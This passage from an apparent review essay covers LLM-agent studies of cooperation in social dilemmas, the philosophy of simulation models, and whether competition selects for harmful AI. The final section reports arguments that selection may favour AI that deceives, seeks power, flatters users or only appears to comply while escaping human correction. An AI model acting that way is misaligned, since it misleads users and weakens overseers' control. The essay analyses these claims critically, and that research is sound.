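Three other studies have agents play against each other, but differ in what is passed on. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulates 512 users who each choose a language model and an attitude, Collective or Selfish. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) extends an earlier study by Willis, Yali Du and Joel Leibo to newer models from three providers. In both studies, language models write strategies in words and then turn them into programs, so the researchers don't have to query a model in every round. *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game* (Kumar, Singh and colleagues, 2026)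 evolves constitutions, ranked lists of plain-language rules that all members of a team follow.

| Experiment | What a new agent inherits | How selection works |
|---|---|---|
| Donor game | The survivors' strategies, as advice | The richest half survives |
| Arithmetic market | A rewritten system prompt | Bankrupt agents make way for copies of profitable ones |
| Hundreds of users | A model and an attitude, but not a particular program | Users tend to imitate others who earned more |
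| Cross-provider study | An attitude | High scorers reproduce more often and replace random agents |
| Constitutions | A rewritten constitution for the whole team | A search looks for rules that score well against the current opponents |

Willis and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each write 512 programs per attitude for each of three games. In the public goods game, players decide whether to contribute to a shared pot. In the collective-risk game, everyone receives a benefit if at least half the group contributes. In the common-pool game, players harvest a resource that can run out. Users who copy another user adopt that user's model and attitude, but draw a new program at random from the matching collection, since people rarely know exactly which strategy their assistant follows.

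The next table shows where populations settled after 2,000 generations. Welfare is 0% at the lowest total payoff the game allows and 100% at the highest.

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common pool | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

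Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups do better because some of them consist entirely of Collective users, and those groups earn more than others. But in the public goods game, players in larger groups also have less individual incentive to contribute. The game doubles the pot and shares it equally, so each player gets back half of their own contribution in a group of four but only 3% in a group of 64.

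In Zúñiga Bolívar's study, populations of 12 agents with aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitudes play a repeated prisoner's dilemma until one attitude takes over. If payoffs had no effect, an attitude's chance of taking over would equal its starting share of the population. The aggressive attitude did worse than this. When it started with four of the 12 agents, it took over in 2% to 27% of runs, depending on the model and prompt, compared with a benchmark of one third. When it started with eight, it took over in 12% to 65% of runs, compared with two thirds. Making 10% of moves go wrong removed most of this disadvantage, and the aggressive attitude then took over in 52% to 77% of runs when it started with eight agents.

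In Kumar and colleagues' experiment, two teams of three agents played a public goods game with punishment. Blue started with a cooperative constitution and Red with one that favoured free-riding, and a language model rewrote the two constitutions in turn over 30 generations. Both teams' scores rose to about 0.78, from 0.37 for Blue and 0.18 for Red. The final scores were nearly the same whether the pot was multiplied by 1.2, 1.5, 2 or 3.

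Kumar and colleagues interpret this as a stable equilibrium, but the scoring formula suggests a simpler explanation:

$$\text{score} = 0.5 \times \text{use of the pool} + 0.3 \times \text{survival} - 0.2 \times \text{free-riding within the team}$$

Nobody can die in this game, so survival always adds 0.3 and the highest possible score is 0.8, which both teams nearly reached. The formula penalised free-riding even for the team that began as free-riders, so Red's move away from it is unsurprising. When Kumar and colleagues instead rewarded Red for lowering Blue's score, Blue averaged only 0.20 in the generations that ran without errors. The main result also comes from a single run, although the runs with other growth factors ended similarly.

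### Contracts, mediators and repetition

Willis and colleagues conclude that large populations of agents will need institutions that support cooperation. *CoopEval* compares four mechanisms (repeating the game, reputation systems, mediators and contracts) across four social dilemmas. Without these mechanisms, recent models consistently defected in games played only once, whether or not they reasoned before answering. Contracts and mediation were the most effective at getting capable models to cooperate. Repeating the game was less effective when agents' partners varied.

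The usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 show why contracts and mediators can work in a single encounter. Suppose both players sign a contract that requires anyone who defects against a cooperator to give that cooperator 3 points. Each player then does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. Against a cooperator, cooperating earns 3 points, while defecting earns 2 instead of 5. Against a defector, cooperating also earns 3 points, while defecting earns 1.

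A mediator is a third party that can move on a player's behalf. It might cooperate if both players hand over their decision and defect if only one does. If one player hands over the decision, the other gets a payoff of 3 by doing the same and at most 1 by playing independently. Neither arrangement depends on how a partner has behaved or will react later. Repeated play does depend on this, so it may be less reliable when agents meet partners that respond differently.

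### Do the agents respond to payoffs?

Selection can change a population even if no agent in it adapts, as in the arithmetic market. The evolutionary models in earlier sections assume that only a game's payoffs matter. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* by multiplying every payoff by the same number. This is like stating amounts in cents instead of dollars, so it should not affect an agent whose choices depend only on payoffs.

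Five language models played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against copies of themselves, in 10,000 games altogether. The prompt told a story about a criminal interrogation. At the original scale, each player received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, that player received no penalty and the cooperator received 10. Han and colleagues multiplied these penalties by ten different factors between 0.01 and 1,000. Cooperation changed in every model:

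| Model | Lowest cooperation rate at any scale | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

The models often changed in opposite directions, so their average varied by only 15 percentage points. The largest changes occurred at the small scales, where penalties were often fractions. This could be related to how models process decimals, but the experiment was not designed to find the cause.

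Han and colleagues compared the models with a simulated population that evolves by imitation. Payoff scale matters in such a population because larger payoffs make selection stronger. When payoffs are tiny, always-defect, always-cooperate, tit for tat and win-stay, lose-shift coexist almost at random, but always-defect takes over as payoffs grow. The language models showed the opposite trend on average. At every scale from 0.25 upwards, their play most resembled always-defect in 26% to 31% of cases, while always-defect made up 45% to 100% of the evolving population.

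This mismatch means that a modeller can't assume language-model agents will behave like an evolved population with the same payoffs. It doesn't refute the evolutionary model, because the language models were not under selection. The language models also reciprocated less than the theory of repeated games suggests. In all five models, an agent's next move depended more on its own last move than on its partner's, a pattern similar to that of the moody conditional cooperators in experiments with people.

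*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) found even less response to incentives. In its game, six players start with 40 units each and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool does not reach 120, everyone loses their remaining units with probability *p*. If the players split the target equally, each keeps 20 units. If nobody contributes, each keeps 40(1 − *p*) on average. The group therefore does better by contributing nothing when *p* is below one half, and by reaching the target when *p* is above one half.

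Huynh and colleagues tested the same models as Han and colleagues, but replaced GPT-5.4 Nano with GPT-5.6 Luna. All but Grok contributed about an equal share of the target at every positive level of risk. When there was no risk, GPT gave nothing, but the other four still contributed between 18 units (Qwen) and 37 (Grok). In an earlier experiment with the same rules, groups of people reached the target in half their games at 90% risk and in none at 10%.

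The models' answers to questions did not always match their play. When asked which plan would earn more at a given risk, Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly answered correctly, yet they contributed almost the same amount at low and high risk. Huynh and colleagues also placed each model with five scripted partners. The model played the best reply in only 186 of 1,000 games, and in all 186 that reply happened to be the equal share.

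Huynh and colleagues used the payoffs from games between different models to calculate which model would spread by imitation. In a population of six agents, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which contributed least. Members of a group share the same outcome, so whoever contributes less always earns more than the rest, even if the whole group suffers. At 90% risk, groups reached the target 47% of the time under this selection, compared with 76% if a model was picked at random. In populations of 30, where agents play in many different groups, selection favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk. Nowak and colleagues found a similar disadvantage for cooperators in their models of tiny populations.

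The level of selection can also matter, as it did for the signalling robots. Huynh and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Luis Celiktemel and others in which prompts evolved towards defection under individual selection but stayed prosocial under group selection.

The preliminary study *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) simulated language-model agents that reasoned in natural language and adopted strategies by comparing themselves with one another in pairs. The simulations reproduced the cooperation dynamics of earlier mathematical models with punishment.

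### What the models already know

Axelrod's simulation started with random strings and the signalling robots started with random weights, but a language model has already learned from decades of writing about the prisoner's dilemma, tit for tat and public goods. A population of such agents can therefore start with strategies that took other simulations many generations to evolve. Vallinder and Hughes add that a particular game may be more common in one model's training data than in another's, which could explain some of the differences between models.

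Zúñiga Bolívar's experiment is a partial check. One prompt described the repeated prisoner's dilemma in game-theory terms, and another disguised it as a real-world situation such as a trade negotiation. The next table shows how often the aggressive attitude took over when eight of the 12 agents started with it and no agent made mistakes.

| Model | Game-theory terms | Disguised game |
|---|---|---|
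| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36% | 60% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22% | 46% |

Strategies with the same attitude also varied more in behaviour when the game was disguised. Both results would make sense if models drew on a few well-known textbook strategies once they recognised the game, but they don't prove this. The extra step of turning a plan for a trade negotiation into a program for the prisoner's dilemma could also have changed the strategies.

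Smaller changes in wording can also affect how much agents contribute. When Huynh and colleagues reworded their prompt without changing the rules, Grok's average contribution fell from 35 units to 21. When they removed two phrases that hinted at equal shares, Qwen's contribution rose from 18 to 35. Telling agents that only their own final payoff mattered cut Claude's contribution at zero risk from 21 units to almost nothing. Some of the apparent generosity may therefore have arisen because the prompt left out the player's goal.

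Telling a language-model agent that it is cooperative can make it cooperate less than telling it that it is selfish. Han and colleagues found this effect in Qwen and Grok at every payoff scale, and in all five models at the two smallest scales. The game was presented as a criminal interrogation, so "cooperative" might have suggested helping the police, though they did not test this explanation.

The effect of language is harder to isolate. In Han and colleagues' study, the effect of payoff scale differed by a factor of about two between prompt languages within each model. However, the Arabic and Chinese prompts described the payoffs as penalties and then told agents to maximise their reward, and this inconsistency may explain the differences. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* evolved prompts in English, French and Hindi for 100 generations among 50 GPT-4o agents on various networks.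 Cooperation lasted in all three languages, but its stability depended on the language and the network.

A neutral control cannot remove this prior knowledge, since the same model still writes the new prompts.

### How quickly the results age

A ranking of models by cooperativeness can change with the model version, the game or the instructions. GPT-4o was the least cooperative of three models in the 2024 donor game, while its successor GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of four in Zúñiga Bolívar's study. In Willis and colleagues' groups of 64, however, the selfish version of GPT-5.4 Mini made up 65% of the population in the public goods game and 80% in the collective-risk game.

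Whether a new version of a model behaves differently can also depend on the test. When Zúñiga Bolívar started with equal numbers of each attitude and described the game in game-theory terms, aggression took over in 2% of runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The earlier study had found 4% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the two versions look almost identical in this test. But when eight of the 12 agents started out aggressive, aggression took over in 36% of runs with the older model and 12% with the newer one. With GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 Mini, the figures were 66% and 22%. These differences are too large to come from chance in the selection runs alone. However, each of the newer figures comes from a single set of 75 strategies, and the same model might write different ones if asked again.

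Many of the 2026 experiments used smaller, cheaper models, because simulating a population takes many queries. Willis and colleagues also limited how much the models reasoned before writing their strategies, to save money. The results may not carry over to larger models or to the same models with more time to reason.

Repeating the experiments on new models need not cost much. A run of the donor game cost Vallinder and Hughes about $10 with Claude, $7 with GPT-4o and 9 cents with Gemini. But to compare old and new versions fairly, researchers must run both under the same conditions while both are still available. Zúñiga Bolívar estimates that mistakes reduced cooperative takeovers by 6 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 13 for its predecessor in the earlier study. Because he did not rerun the older model, he could not tell whether the reduction was smaller because Claude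 had become more robust or because the two studies differed.

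## What a simulation can show about real agents

Experiments with language-model agents at least use the kind of software their results are about. Most of the other simulations only model animals, people or firms, so a conclusion about the real agents needs an argument that connects the model to them.

### Runs, frequencies and proofs

One run of a simulation shows that a result can follow from a particular set of assumptions, starting conditions and random numbers. Axelrod needed only one successful run to learn that a strategy better than tit for tat could evolve against his eight fixed programs. Many runs also show how often a result occurs in the model. A better strategy evolved in 11 of Axelrod's 40 runs, which puts the long-run frequency between about 16% and 43%. A thousand more runs would narrow that range, but they would not show whether real agents behave like those in the model.

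A mathematical proof can cover every case of a certain kind at once. For any number of rounds *n* above two, tit for tat spreads among defectors when its share of the population exceeds 1/(2*n* − 3). Simulation alone could not establish this, because each run covers only one value of *n*. But the proof assumes an infinitely large population, two strategies and the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, so it does not cover a real population that differs in any of these respects.

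Proofs and simulation runs, however many, are not observations of the world. Arnold (2013), in *Simulation Models of the Evolution of Cooperation as Proofs of Logical Possibilities*, therefore distinguishes logical from real possibility. A result is logically possible if it follows from a model's assumptions without contradiction, but it may still be impossible in nature. Arnold (2015), in *How Models Fail*, gives the example of a perpetual motion machine, which is logically possible but contradicts the laws of physics.

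### Truces in the trenches

Arnold also argues that, in 30 years, researchers had practically never explained an actual case of cooperation with a simulation of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. He examines two well-known attempts.

The first example is Axelrod's own. On parts of the Western Front in the First World War, soldiers avoided shooting to kill as long as the enemy did the same. Axelrod took the facts from the historian Tony Ashworth's study and interpreted these truces as reciprocity in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Ashworth himself gave many more causes, including sympathy for the enemy, loyalty within units, bad weather and shared routines such as breakfast times. The most important was the type of troops, because elite units did not take part. Truces held in only about a third of cases, whereas cooperation prevailed in Axelrod's simulations.

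A modeller can make the model fit the elite units by assuming that they valued courage more than survival, which changes their payoffs. But nobody can measure those payoffs, so the assumption restates what Ashworth found in the records. If elite units had been the only ones to keep truces, a modeller could have chosen payoffs to fit that too.

Even without exact payoffs, the model predicts that truces would be rarer where the opposing units changed more often, because they had less time to reward or punish each other. A historian could check this, but sympathy could explain the same pattern, since it would also have had less time to develop.

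How much unmeasured payoffs matter depends on the other conditions. The next table shows the share of the population that tit for tat must exceed to spread among defectors, both with the usual payoffs and in another prisoner's dilemma where the temptation is only 2 and the reward 1.5.

| Rounds per encounter | Payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 | Payoffs 2, 1.5, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14% | 40% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 2% |

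In long encounters, a small group of reciprocators can spread with either set of payoffs, so a rough estimate of the payoffs may be enough. With more strategies, however, small changes to the simulation can change which strategy comes first. When Arnold simulated seven strategies with the usual payoffs, tit for tat was the most common after 50 generations. Raising the reward from 3 to 3.5 put always-cooperate first instead. In another simulation, always-defect replaced tit for tat in first place when one strategy was added to a list of ten.

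### Sticklebacks and their companions

The second attempt concerns small fish that live in shoals. When a predator approaches, one or more often swim towards it to inspect it, and pairs usually go closer than single fish. In 1987, the biologist Manfred Milinski used a mirror to give a stickleback an apparent companion. If the companion stayed behind, the real fish stopped advancing. Milinski concluded that the fish were playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a strategy like tit for tat.

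But a fish might also advance with a companion because it is less likely to be the one eaten. In a prisoner's dilemma, a fish does better by hanging back while its companion advances than by advancing too. If company reduces the risk enough, the fish does better by advancing too, and it needs no threat of retaliation to keep going. Both explanations predict that a fish will stop when its companion does, so researchers would have to measure the payoffs in survival and reproduction to decide between them. Ten years later, Milinski and Geoff Parker concluded that the data were not sufficient to settle whether the behaviour was cooperative at all.

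Arnold adds that Lee Dugatkin's 1997 survey of cooperation among animals found no case where researchers could successfully apply any of the model's many versions. The biologist Peter Hammerstein went further in 2003 and wrote that most repeated interactions between animals are not repeated games.

Greenwood and Ashlock (2019), in *On the Study of Human Cooperation via Computer Simulation*, make a similar complaint about models of human cooperation. They see little progress in 25 years of research and blame artificial rules that do not match how people act. They criticise spatial games, weak selection and the Moran process, in which one agent at a time reproduces and its offspring replaces another, among other things. Greenwood (2016), in *On the Use of Spatial Games in Explaining Human Cooperation*, had argued that the Moran process and weak selection make it hard for agents on a grid to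 switch strategies, and that this contributes to overestimates of cooperation. Most experiments with people on grids suggest that the models do overestimate it. But in the experiments by Rand and colleagues, cooperation was stable under roughly the conditions that a weak-selection model had predicted, so a model with unrealistic rules can still make a successful prediction.

### Does a model have to include every cause?

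In his 2008 book *Explaining Altruism*, Arnold held that a simulation explains something only if it represents all known relevant causes, gives stable results within the accuracy of measurement, and shows something we could not have deduced without it. Zollman, in a review of the book, objects that much of physics would fail the first requirement. Physicists use frictionless planes because leaving out friction shows the effect of other forces. Zollman also points out that many modellers only want to show that something is possible or to explore potential causes, so it is unfair to call their work a failure for not explaining a particular case.

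The comparison with physics is limited because a physicist can polish a surface and check that the results approach those of the frictionless model, but a historian cannot remove sympathy from trench warfare. Arnold argues in *How Models Fail* that if a model includes only some of the causes, researchers must be able to tell their effects apart from those of the other causes.

Zollman answers the demand for stable results by pointing out that altruism does not evolve everywhere, so a model in which it nearly always evolved would be suspicious. This is a good defence when the outcome depends on something observable, such as how closely the signalling robots were related, but it is weaker when the outcome depends on a choice with no clear counterpart in the world, such as whether all agents on a grid update at the same time.

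Zollman also disputes the claim that simulations have been useless to empirical researchers. He notes that Arnold's evidence about animals relies mainly on Dugatkin's survey, and that simulations have inspired at least some laboratory experiments with people. Fields, in *Empirical Support and Relevance for Models of the Evolution of Cooperation*, adds that Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis used ethnographic, biological and psychological evidence in their models of cooperation. Arnold accepts that newer models are better connected to laboratory experiments, but still sees a gap between field research and both the models and the experiments. He cites a 2012 survey by Guala, who found that Bowles and Gintis had used an ethnographic study as evidence for costly punishment when it did not support that account.

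Fields accepts the narrower criticism that most of these models cannot show which physical or mental abilities cooperation requires, because their agents can cooperate or defect from the start. The experiments with signalling robots come closer to showing this, because the robots had to evolve their ways of finding food and responding to light.

### When a counterexample is informative

A simulation that represents no particular case can still serve as a refuting machine, which means it can prove a general belief wrong. If people believe that certain assumptions always lead to a certain result, a modeller can program those assumptions and look for an exception.

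The economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of neighbourhoods is the best-known example. Agents of two colours live on a board and move if too few of their neighbours share their colour. Even if every agent is content when only 30% of its neighbours share its colour, the population becomes strongly segregated. Segregation in a city therefore does not prove that its residents want it.

Arnold considers Schelling's model more useful than Axelrod's because researchers can ask people what kind of neighbourhood they would accept, and because its result also holds on boards with a different geometry. He therefore regards Schelling's mechanism as a real possibility, though racism or income differences may still be the main cause of segregation in a given city.

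A simulation can refute a belief only if the belief includes the assumptions that produce the simulation's result. In a simulation by Rudolf Schüßler, cheaters could leave their partners before anyone retaliated, yet cooperators did better. Cooperators stayed together, so cheaters looking for a new partner mostly found other cheaters. Schüßler thought this cast doubt on a claim he attributed to the sociologists Émile Durkheim and Talcott Parsons, that rational egoists cannot form stable cooperative relations. Arnold replies that these sociologists were concerned with human beings and their psychology. They could accept Schüßler's result for simulated agents and still deny that human egoists would cooperate.

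A belief that allows exceptions is harder to refute, because a counterexample may be one of the exceptions. Nowak and May's grid refuted the belief that cooperation always requires memory. To challenge the weaker belief that cooperation usually requires memory, a modeller has to show that it occurs without memory under a wide range of plausible conditions. The grid gives mixed evidence on this, because when agents update one at a time, cooperation survives only if the temptation to defect is low enough.

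Even when a simulation correctly shows that an outcome is possible, the result can be trivial. Arnold makes this criticism of Axelrod's finding that cooperation can succeed, because game theorists had known since the 1950s that mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium of the repeated game. But this result, known as the folk theorem, shows only that cooperation can last once players have established it. Axelrod's second experiment was informative because its populations reached cooperation from random strategies, even if, as Binmore objects, other starting points and longer runs can end differently.

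A result can also be trivial because the modeller was free to choose assumptions that produce it. In some simulations from Arnold's doctoral research, unconditional cooperators became more common than cooperators who retaliate, because the retaliators were badly coordinated and kept hurting each other. He named this effect "slip stream altruism", but later argued that it was unsurprising because a modeller with so much freedom to vary the model can find all kinds of outcomes.

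A simulation that shows something is possible is most informative when people had reason to think it impossible and the modeller did not choose the assumptions to produce it. The pricing simulations nearly meet these conditions, because standard learning programs reached high prices without an agreement. The German petrol-station study then provided separate evidence from a real market.

### Will competition select for harmful AI systems?

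In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that competition between companies and between militaries will favour AI agents that deceive others and gain power. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) draws on that paper and asserts that AI meets the conditions for natural selection, since many developers will make different systems and competition will determine which traits spread.

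*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It argues that because people select AI systems that are useful to them, the systems will tend to be submissive and sycophantic rather than domineering. This could also be harmful, for example if a system confirms a user's delusions. Both arguments depend on selection acting on AI systems, but they differ on what it rewards. The arithmetic market of Pilgrim and colleagues shows how much this difference can matter, since two payment rules selected for opposite behaviour in agents that all ran on the same model.

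Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, distinguish two processes that could shape an AI system. They compare gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights during training, to the development of a single organism. When developers, customers and regulators choose which systems to use, copy or ban, the process is more like natural selection. Hammond and colleagues consider it plausible that evolution favoured aggression and deception in humans, and think competitive training could do the same in AI, for example if developers select systems by their performance relative to others.

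Suppose an agent can pay 1 point to destroy 3 of a rival's points. This lowers its own score, so selection on absolute scores works against it. If selection instead compares an agent's score with the average of the other agents in a group of *N*, attacking changes its relative score by

$$\frac{3}{N-1} - 1$$

The attacker gains 2 points of relative score in a group of two and half a point in a group of three. It gains nothing in a group of four and loses in larger groups, because damage to one rival affects the average less as the group grows. Competition may therefore favour harmful behaviour between two dominant firms but not in a market with many.

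Hammond and colleagues also cite the donor game as evidence that language models have different dispositions under selection. They describe cooperation among Claude agents as consistently high, at around 80% to 90%. This does not match the original results, in which Claude agents began by giving away about half their resources and became more generous in only some of the runs. The donor game also had no neutral control, which weakens the comparison between models.

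### A model in which helping humans is insurance

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) describe one way selection could favour AI that helps people. They model lineages of AI instances that share weights and infrastructure, so one failure can affect a whole lineage. An instance can either use some of its resources to serve humans or use all of them to replicate. After a failure, humans may prefer to restore the instances that served them.

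The following numbers illustrate the mechanism. In nine periods out of ten, an instance that serves humans leaves 1.5 copies on average and a self-directed one leaves 2. In the tenth period, a failure strikes, and humans restore all the helpful instances but only a tenth of the self-directed ones. If a share $f$ of a lineage's instances are helpful, the lineage grows in the long run by an average factor of

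$$G(f) = (2 - 0.5f)^{0.9}\,(0.1 + 0.9f)^{0.1}$$

per period. The factors multiply because each period's growth builds on what survived the one before.

| Helpful instances | Growth in a normal period | Growth in a failure | Long-run growth per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 0.10 | 1.48 |
| 30% | 1.85 | 0.37 | 1.57 |
| All | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.44 |

The lineage grows fastest when 30% of its instances are helpful. Helpful instances slow its growth somewhat in normal periods but protect it from near-extinction in a failure. If humans are worse at telling the two types apart, and restore 70% of helpful instances and 40% of self-directed ones, the lineage grows fastest with no helpful instances.

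Lo and Zhao find such a minimum accuracy in their own model. They also find that if AI systems become good enough at restoring themselves, selection favours no helpful behaviour, however accurate humans are. Accuracy may decline, because checking how AI systems behave takes effort while everyone shares the benefits. Even where selection favours some helpful behaviour, there may be too little for humans to survive. Stronger penalties can favour systems that only appear to comply, so they are not a simple solution.

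### What a selection claim needs

Lo and Zhao's model establishes a logical possibility. To support a forecast about actual AI systems, a selection argument also needs evidence that the systems pass on their differences. Deploying another copy of a model passes on its weights exactly but creates no variation. Training a new model from scratch creates variation, but the new model need not inherit its predecessor's tendency to deceive. Training a model on another's outputs is somewhere in between. An argument about "successful AIs" in general doesn't specify which of these processes would pass on the trait.

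It also needs a known link between the trait and survival. Deceptive systems spread by selection only if deception makes developers or customers more likely to keep or copy them. A trait can become common for other reasons, such as a bias in how developers produce new versions, which is why the arithmetic market needed a neutral control. Real markets rarely have one, but researchers could partly make up for this by comparing systems that companies withdrew because of their behaviour with systems they withdrew for unrelated reasons, such as running costs.

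The model's adaptation process must also match the real one. A company that retrains one model, customers who switch between a few products and users who copy each other's prompts can respond differently to the same payoffs. Hammond and colleagues note that researchers can measure the strength of selection, but that the result usually applies only to the population and activity they studied. AI systems change much faster than animals, so researchers may be able to test a model of AI evolution sooner.

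Some choices will remain unmeasured, and the conclusion should hold across their plausible values. In the restoration example, a moderate change in how well humans recognise helpful systems removed all selection for helping. For language-model agents, these choices also include the wording of prompts and the scale of payoffs. Hammond and colleagues point out that a simulation detailed enough to be accurate may be too complex to analyse. They suggest training smaller models to stand in for advanced ones in a limited setting. Researchers would then have to check that the smaller models respond to selection as the advanced ones do.

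Finally, the claim has to be falsifiable. "Selection favours selfish AI" is hard to test if "selfish" covers almost anything that succeeds. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* counts an AI as selfish if it helps people build more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to interpret, because this reduces human control. Hammond and colleagues ask a more testable question, whether agents rewarded for relative performance become more prone to conflict than those rewarded for absolute performance. An experiment could apply each kind of selection to copies of the same starting population, with a neutral control. If the attack example is right, relative selection should increase attacks in groups of two or three but not in groups of ten. If relative selection made no difference in the small groups, the claim would have failed in the setting most favourable to it.
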